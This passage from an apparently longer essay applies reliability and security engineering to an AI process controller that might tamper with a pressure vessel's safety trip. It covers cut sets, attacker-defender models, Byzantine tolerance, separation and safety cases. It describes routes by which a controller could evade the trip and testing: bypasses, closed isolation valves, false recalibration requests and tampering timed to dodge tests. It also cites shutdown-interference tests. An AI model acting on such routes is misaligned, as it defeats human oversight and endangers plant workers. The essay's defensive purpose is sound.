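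But classifying a failure as systematic doesn't mean that the measures against systematic failures will work on it. According to Schäbe, groups of experts compiled those measures from experience, to make systematic failures negligible compared with random ones. He finds no proof that the measures are sufficient, even for ordinary faults. Most of that experience concerned mistakes that nobody was trying to exploit. A systematic capability rating is only a claim that an element is "free enough" of faults, which makes sense only if demands trigger the remaining faults by chance.

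The definition also ties a systematic failure to a cause whose removal eliminates it. Tampering has at least two causes, the weakness and the search that found it, and a lock on the isolation valve removes only the weakness. The system could still find other weaknesses, so preventing further failures requires stopping the search or keeping the trip out of the system's reach.

### Removing the tendency in training

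One could object that if the search is the lasting cause, the tendency to tamper is a design fault in the controller and can be trained away. The objection identifies the right cause, because if the controller left the trip alone, an undiscovered weakness would again do harm only when an occasional random demand triggered it. Soares and colleagues likewise ask for systems with no incentive to resist correction. Palisade Research's tests offer some evidence that behaviour can change a great deal, since clearer instructions nearly ended the shutdown interference, although this did not test a change in training.

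The plant has a trip because its control system might fail, so the objection is wrong if it treats a well-trained controller as a substitute for a protected trip. Khlaaf distinguishes a system requirement, which states what a system should do, from a safety requirement, which limits the harm it can cause. In her example, the system requirement is that a self-driving car must move into the correct lane before a turn. Analysing the risks of that manoeuvre leads to a safety requirement that the car must not cross a lane boundary if this would force other road users to brake, accelerate or corner sharply. She classes alignment with human values as a system requirement and says that safety processes remain necessary however good the system's intent is.

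The controller must hold the vessel at 8 bar and leave the transmitters alone. The trip must close the feed at 12 bar, whatever the controller does. If the trip depends on the controller meeting its requirement, it no longer provides separate protection.

IEC 61508 has a similar rule for ordinary control systems. An engineer may claim that one fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours (about eleven years) only if its developers treat it as a safety-related system and follow the standard. A plant that relied on the controller's training to keep the trip working would be making that kind of claim for the controller. It would then need evidence that the controller no longer tended to search for weaknesses in the trip, and the controller might recognize the tests meant to provide it.

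Khlaaf also separates safety, which protects the surroundings from a system, from security, which protects a system from hostile agents in its surroundings. The controller is part of the system that could harm people at the plant, but it is also part of the trip's surroundings. Safety engineers might therefore treat its tampering with the trip as an attack and leave it to the security team, while the security team, which looks for intruders, might treat it as a malfunction and leave it to the safety engineers.

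## What reliability engineering can offer against a searching system

Safety and security engineers can start work on tampering without knowing its probability, because part of reliability analysis needs no numbers. A fault tree starts from an unwanted event, in this case gas continuing to flow into the vessel above 12 bar, and traces it back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. A minimal cut set is a combination of failures that together disable the trip, but would not if any one of them were absent. The vessel's trip has five minimal cut sets. Two are single failures, one of the logic solver and one of the shutdown valve, and the other three are failures of pairs of transmitters.

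### Cut sets without probabilities

When wear is the concern, engineers estimate a probability for each cut set and add the results. The 61508 Association's *Reliability*, a guide to calculations for redundant systems, has a general formula for N identical channels of which f may fail without preventing a trip. Before corrections for shared causes and test timing, it is:

PFD(group) = C(N, f + 1) × PFD^(f + 1)

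There are C(N, f + 1) minimal cut sets, one for each way to choose f + 1 of the N channels. For 2oo3, f is 1, so there are three.

A controller that wants the trip out of the way needs only the easiest cut set, so a minimum replaces the sum:

effort to defeat the trip = min effort(K), over every minimal cut set K

Effort here means the access, knowledge and time that the necessary actions take. For the vessel, the list might begin like this:

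| Minimal cut set | What would disable it | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Logic solver | switching on a bypass or loading a changed program | maintenance interface |
| Shutdown valve | keeping its power on from another circuit | cable cabinet |
| Two transmitters | closing both isolation valves | standing beside the vessel |
| Two transmitters | lowering both readings in their settings | instrument network |

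A MooN group can't trip once N − M + 1 of its channels have stopped working, because fewer than M are left to vote. Defeating 2oo3 therefore takes two channels and defeating 1oo3 takes three, but if one maintenance interface serves all the channels, a single action can defeat either. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* notes that the process-industry standard lists the trip's program, bypasses and voting among the functions of that interface. Someone who gains access to it can change 2oo3 to 3oo3, so that one low reading blocks the trip, or bypass the whole function, and adding a fourth transmitter would not prevent either change.

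Nuclear engineers have analysed sabotage this way for almost fifty years. According to Varnado's *Vital Area Identification for Nuclear Facilities*, they developed the methods in the late 1970s and applied them to every nuclear power plant in the United States. *Fault Tree Analysis for Vital Area Identification* (Varnado and Ortiz, 1979) describes an early version. A later guide from Sandia National Laboratories, *Vital Area Identification for U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Nuclear Power* (2008), starts from the plant's existing risk model and replaces each malicious act with the areas where someone could carry it out. Two acts possible from the same room then need only one entry, and a shared maintenance interface shows up the same way. The IAEA's *Identification and Categorization of Sabotage Targets, and Identification of Vital Areas* (2024) is the current international guidance.

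The same tree also shows what to protect. *A Systematic Method for Identifying Vital Areas at Complex Nuclear Facilities* (2005) inverts it to find the minimum path sets, the smallest groups of items that prevent sabotage if all of them stay protected. For the vessel, one path set is the logic solver, the valve and any two transmitters. With 1oo3 voting, the set would need only one transmitter. In general, the plant has to protect M transmitters under MooN voting, so arrangements that need fewer votes leave fewer transmitters to protect.

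A fault tree combines only the failures that someone has put into it. Nuclear analysts leave out acts that are beyond the attackers their regulator tells them to plan for, but an engineer has no such limit for a controller whose abilities may grow with the next software update. A safer rule for a searching system is to treat everything it can write to as failed, even if no one knows how it would cause the failure, and then check that a complete path set remains. The engineer then works from a list of connections, which is shorter and easier to inspect than a list of weaknesses.

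### Attackers and defenders with budgets

Cut sets rank the routes but don't tell a plant manager how to divide a budget among them. Vicki Bier, an American risk analyst, and her colleagues modelled that decision in several papers from 2002 on. In some of them, an attack's chance of success depends only on what the defender spends on each component. In another, the chances are fixed and the defender tries to make attacks as costly as possible. Hausken (2007), in *Strategic Defense and Attack for Series and Parallel Reliability Systems*, lets both sides choose. If the defender puts effort t into a component and the attacker puts in T, the component survives with probability:

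p = t^m / (t^m + T^m)

The exponent m sets how much a lead in effort matters. At m = 0, effort makes no difference and each side wins half the time, while at very high m, the side that puts in slightly more wins almost every time.

Suppose that disabling the trip is worth 27 points to the controller and costs the plant 27, that m is 1, and that a unit of attack costs twice as much as a unit of defence. The controller can attack the logic solver or the valve, and defeating either is enough. In Hausken's solution, both sides spend 4 points on each component. This buys the plant twice as much effort, so each component survives with probability 2/(2 + 1), or 2/3. The trip needs both:

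P(trip survives) = (2/3)² = 4/9

The controller succeeds more often than not, although it must spend twice as many points for the same effort. Its expected net gain is 27 × 5/9 − 8 = 7 points. If either of two components could stop the vessel by itself, each side would spend 2 points on each component. The controller would have to defeat both, which has probability 1/9, so it would spend 4 points for an expected return of 3. In Hausken's model, the controller then gives up and the defender needs to spend almost nothing. That last step is doubtful, because an attack would become worthwhile again if the plant were really left undefended.

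The calculation explains why a single valve shared by every channel is so hard to defend, but its results are only as reliable as its assumptions about the opponent. If m is 2 instead of 1 in the first case, the controller's gain of 7 points becomes a loss of about 4. Hausken treats m, the unit costs and the target's value to each side as empirical questions, and nobody has measured m for a controller and a shutdown valve. An engineer can read part of the controller's gain from its scoring rules. Its unit cost is less certain, because a system that has found a weakness can reuse it with almost no effort.

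Levitin and Hausken (2008), in *Protection vs. redundancy in homogeneous parallel systems*, ask whether to buy more components or protect existing ones. Their *Redundancy vs. Protection in Defending Parallel Systems Against Unintentional and Intentional Impacts* also covers accidents, and distinguishes protection that works against both accidents and attacks from protection that works against only one. For the vessel, a locked and heated cabinet protects a transmitter from both frost and tampering, while a password protects it only from intruders.

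More components can even make matters worse. If tampering disables each transmitter with probability q, independently of the others, it defeats a 2oo3 group with probability:

3q² − 2q³

The group's failure probability equals q, the failure probability of a single transmitter, when q is one half. If q is 0.6, the group fails with probability 0.65, so a single transmitter would be more reliable. Wang, Ren and colleagues, in *Improving System Reliability against Rational Attacks under Given Resources*, likewise warn that extra components and voters may not raise reliability when attacks cause the failures. *On the reliability and availability of replicated and rejuvenating systems* gives a time limit after which replicated computers under stealth attack are less reliable than a single machine. A long search raises q, so the limit matters for a controller that runs for years.

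### Tolerating a channel that lies

One branch of reliability theory assumes nothing about how a broken component behaves. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) studies computers that must agree even though some may send false and conflicting messages. It presents the problem as a story about generals who must all attack or all retreat, when some may be traitors.

Three generals can't reliably coordinate if one of them is a traitor. Suppose a lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, but the other lieutenant reports that the commander ordered a retreat. Either the other lieutenant is lying or the commander gave two different orders, and the first lieutenant can't tell which. If there is a fourth general, each of the three lieutenants can pass on the order he received and follow the majority. If a lieutenant is the traitor, the commander's order and the other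 loyal lieutenant's report outvote his false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants compare the same three orders and reach the same decision.

Coping with f traitors takes at least 3f + 1 generals. If six generals could cope with two traitors, then three could cope with one by each playing the parts of two, but three generals cannot cope with one traitor.

This problem arises on the vessel if it has several processors instead of one logic solver. A failing transmitter might send a signal so close to the trip setting that one processor reads it as above 12 bar and another as below. Lamport and colleagues point out that connecting all the processors to the same wire doesn't prevent this. The processors have to compare what they each received.

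With a single voter that everyone can trust, fewer channels are enough. Two requirements determine the number. A real demand must produce M votes even if f channels stay silent, so M can be at most N − f. And f lying channels must not be able to cause a false trip, so M must be at least f + 1. Together these give:

N ≥ 2f + 1

The vessel's three transmitters can tolerate false readings of any kind from one of them. If the plant accepts false trips, it can use 1oo(f + 1) voting, where f is the number of transmitters that may give false readings, so three transmitters would tolerate false readings from two.

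This guarantee is much stronger than a failure rate because it holds whether a transmitter is worn out or under an adversary's control. Lamport and colleagues consider a faulty processor guided by a "malicious intelligence". They show that unforgeable signatures remove the need for 3f + 1 participants. They also note that anyone who has seen a signed message can send it again, so the messages need sequence numbers. Signed and numbered readings would expose a recording like the one at Natanz if someone replayed it between the transmitter and the logic solver. They wouldn't help if the transmitter itself sent false readings, or if a closed isolation valve had trapped the gas it was measuring.

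Without signatures, the number of messages in the last round of the procedure rises steeply, from 6 for one traitor among four to 120 for two among seven and 3,024 for three among ten. Lamport and colleagues think that tolerating arbitrary faults inherently takes a lot of resources and that only assumptions about the faults can reduce the amount needed.

The theorem also takes f as given. For wear, an engineer can support f = 1 with failure rates and a beta factor. But a command that works on all three transmitters makes them all give false readings at once. Against such a command, an engineer can support f = 1 only by showing from the design that the controller has no route to more than one transmitter.

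### Removing routes by design

In a de-energise-to-trip design, the valve closes when it loses power. This defeats every attack that works by interrupting something, because cutting a cable or crashing the logic solver closes the valve. The designer can extend the principle to data by counting a missing, late or implausible reading as a vote to trip. Carrone advises rejecting an input that looks wrong instead of trying to correct it, since nobody knows why it is wrong. To hold the valve open, the controller then has to do something harder, such as keeping the power on or sending believable false readings. However, any failed connection also causes a false trip, and anyone who can cut a wire can stop production.

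The next measure is to remove every path by which the controller can write to the trip. The controller then can't change the trip's program, alter transmitter settings or set bypasses over the network. It also can't use forcing, the function that lets a technician override an input or output with a fixed value during a test. IEC 61511 allows forcing while the trip is in service only if it is supplemented by procedures and access security, and the forcing must be announced or raise an alarm. That alarm should go to a panel that the controller can't alter. The drawback is that engineers lose remote maintenance, so someone has to walk to the logic solver to change a setting.

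Physical separation makes it easier to check that no path connects the control system to the trip. An example in the guidance to IEC 61511 puts the two in separate equipment, so that each can have its own locks. It also builds them with different technologies, which usually means different maintenance interfaces. The plant also cannot share sensors between the two, as some sites do.

Operators still want to see the trip's readings on their screens. A data diode allows this by sending light down a glass fibre from a laser at one end to a detector at the other. As Ladkin explains, no data can physically travel back. The diode is therefore better evidence of one-way flow than a firewall, which relies on software and settings. But the trip can't receive a reset command or an acknowledgement through the diode.

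One-way links have another drawback when the controller is the adversary. The controller would learn from the trip's diagnostic data when a transmitter has frozen or the valve has stuck, so the data should go directly to the operators. But then a cooperative controller can't report such faults, and the plant has to pay for a separate display.

Systems that are separate on a drawing may be connected in the plant. Ladkin's list of weaknesses at nuclear sites includes undocumented internet connections, infected software updates from suppliers, and links to business systems, such as those that let operators log in only when they are on shift. An engineer has to trace the cables, and trace them again after every modification.

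Even if the controller is perfectly separated from the transmitters, it can still affect them through the gas, because it sets the pressure they measure. It might find a way of running the vessel that clogs or freezes the thin tubing connecting the transmitters to the vessel. Adding a channel that measures a different quantity removes many of the ways the controller could defeat the measurement. A strain gauge on the vessel's wall, for example, responds to the stretching of the steel, so neither clogged tubing nor a closed isolation valve affects it. The controller would have to find a state that makes both kinds of instrument read wrongly at once. If it also can't see whether it has succeeded with one of them, it can't work on them separately, which makes the search far longer.

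Strain gauges also respond to temperature, so this channel would probably cause more false trips than a pressure transmitter. The channel also needs its own spare parts and trained technicians. If it has its own maintenance interface, the plant has to protect that too.

### A channel with nothing to find

The remaining measure is a channel simple enough to verify completely, such as the pressure switch and relay that cut the valve's power at 13 bar. It has no program, no network connection and no hidden maintenance mode. A tester can try every combination of its inputs, so a controller can't find one that the tester missed.

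Littlewood and Rushby's bound for a possibly perfect channel still partly holds against a system that searches for faults, because a perfect channel has none to find. This is an inference, since they wrote about demands that arrive by chance. Once the controller can make the complicated channel, A, fail at will, the bound depends only on the probability that the simple channel, B, is perfect.

The remaining number also means something different here. A 10 percent chance that B is imperfect is the chance that B has a fault that the controller may find and then use every time, not the chance that B fails on any given demand. If B has no such fault, it withstands the search for as long as the plant runs. If a hundred plants use the same relay circuit, either all of them have the fault or none do.

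Perfection also applies only within the specification. Suppose the switch, relay and valve together take two seconds to stop the gas, and the controller can drive the pressure from 13 bar to above 15 in one second. The switch does exactly what the designers specified, and the vessel still exceeds its limit. The controller might also heat the vessel until the steel can no longer hold 15 bar. With A already defeated, the chance that the vessel is unprotected at a demand is therefore at most:

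P(B is not perfect) + P(the controller can leave B's specification) + P(B has worn out)

Engineers can reduce the second term with physical limits. A plate in the feed line with a small hole in it could keep the pressure from rising faster than 1 bar per second, whatever the controller does. It would also limit how much gas the plant can process.

Simplicity does the most harm in the third term. A switch gives no reading, so nobody notices that it has stuck until someone tests it. If it fails this way five times per million hours, a yearly test gives a PFDavg of 0.022, and lowering that to 0.0055 requires a test every three months. These figures also assume that the controller can't detect when the switch has stuck. If B acts on the same shutdown valve as A, the valve remains a cut set of its own, so B should have a separate valve.

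### Tests, false trips and people

Unannounced tests make it harder for the controller to restore the transmitters' settings just before a technician arrives. If the controller disables the trip for a fraction u of the year and technicians run k tests at random moments, the chance that at least one of them catches it is:

1 − (1 − u)^k

Random tests are likely to catch lengthy tampering but not brief, well-timed tampering. With monthly tests at random times, a controller that tampers for a quarter of the year has a 97 percent chance of being caught that year. One that tampers for only 44 hours a year, which was enough for an accident every year in the earlier example, has a 6 percent chance.

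The formula also assumes that the controller can't recognize a test in time to undo its changes, so testers can't isolate one transmitter at a time. The most convincing test is to raise the vessel's own pressure to 12 bar by hand, because that is a real demand. But this stops production each time and brings the vessel closer to its limit with a trip that may not work, so somebody has to stand by with an independent gauge and a manual valve. Plants also have good reason to announce tests, because an operator who doesn't know about one may mistake it for an emergency.

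Most of the design measures make false trips more likely, which reduces production and can also weaken the protection itself. Staff who have seen ten false trips in a month will be tempted to bypass the channel that caused them. A controller could benefit from this without any access to the trip. If rough operation sets off the strain gauge often enough, someone may switch the gauge off, and the controller's score will then rise. Every trip that interrupts production also increases what the controller gains by preventing the next one. An engineer who chooses 1oo3 to make tampering harder therefore has to keep false trips rare, or staff will bypass it.

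People can defeat all of these measures because they have access to the equipment. In the Norwegian records, they unintentionally caused at least eight of the thirteen shared transmitter failures. A controller that sends maintenance requests could falsely report that three transmitters read high and ask for recalibration. A technician who trusted it would then lower all three readings, which is a single action in the fault tree.

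The guidance to IEC 61511 sensibly limits access to named, trained people who have written approval with a reason, and has software record who changed the trip's program and when. The record helps only after a change has been made. To detect a false maintenance request, the technician needs evidence that didn't come from the controller, such as a reading from a portable gauge. Having a second technician check the calibration with a different gauge would make the deception harder, but would double the labour cost.

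### Claims to give up

None of this makes PFDavg wrong as an estimate of wear. Transmitters still freeze and valves still stick when a searching system runs the vessel, and the plant still needs its proof tests. What engineers have to give up is PFDavg as an upper limit on how often the trip fails. If tampering has disabled the trip at a fraction a of demands, and wear gives a PFDavg of 0.005, then:

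P(trip fails at a demand) = (1 − a) × 0.005 + a

If a is 0.01, the result is 0.015, which is three times the calculated figure and outside the SIL 2 band. To stay within SIL 2, the engineer has to show that a is below about 0.005, but the records of transmitter failures contain no information about a.

The beta factor does not set an upper limit on the chance that one act of tampering affects several transmitters. That chance depends on what the transmitters share, which an engineer can find out only by examining the plant.

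Engineers also have to stop relying on "proven in use" against a searching system. This is the standard's term for a component whose service record supports the claim that it has few enough design faults. A logic solver may have run for a million hours at plants whose controllers followed fixed rules. The purchaser can still use that record as evidence that ordinary demands rarely trigger the solver's faults, but it puts no limit on what a search would find.

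### The safety case

The claims that remain are mostly about what the controller can reach, so they don't combine into one number. Engineers in several industries already present such claims in a safety case, a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore installations after the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988. For the vessel, the main claim might be that nothing the controller does can keep the feed open above 13 bar. It would rest on claims like these:

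| Claim | Evidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The controller can't write to the trip | traced cables, a data diode | one undocumented connection |
| The switch and relay have no design fault | tests of every input combination | one combination that fails |
| The pressure can't outrun the valve | the size of the hole in the feed line, timed closures | one closure that takes too long |
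| Wear rarely disables the switch channel | failure records, proof tests | more failures than the records predict |
| Nobody changes the trip on the controller's word alone | independent gauges, access records | one unverified recalibration |

Only the fourth claim is statistical. A single counterexample refutes any of the others, so the assessor should pay people to look for one. The assessor could also let a copy of the controller search for one in a simulator of the trip. A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence than it seems. By Littlewood and Strigini's rule for failure-free running, if a million random trials have found nothing and the assessor has no other information, there is only an even chance that the next million will also find nothing. Most of the support for the argument therefore has to come from the inspection of the cables and the exhaustive test of the relay.

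A safety case can also become a way of defending a decision already made. After an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and all 14 people aboard died, an official review found that the people who wrote the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because they assumed it was safe. The third column of the table offers some protection against this, provided someone independent of the plant's management tries to fill it.

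Engineers have few examples to follow. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) reviewed four fields, including power systems and robotics, and found that developers in all of them made little use of formal verification and runtime monitoring. The paper calls for an assurance framework like the graded certification used in aviation and car making.

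Whatever form it takes, the argument covers only the connections and the controller that the engineers examined. If the plant adds a data link, or an update lets the controller schedule maintenance, every claim that the change affects needs to be checked again. Until then, the plant should run the vessel with its old fixed-rule controller or leave it shut down.
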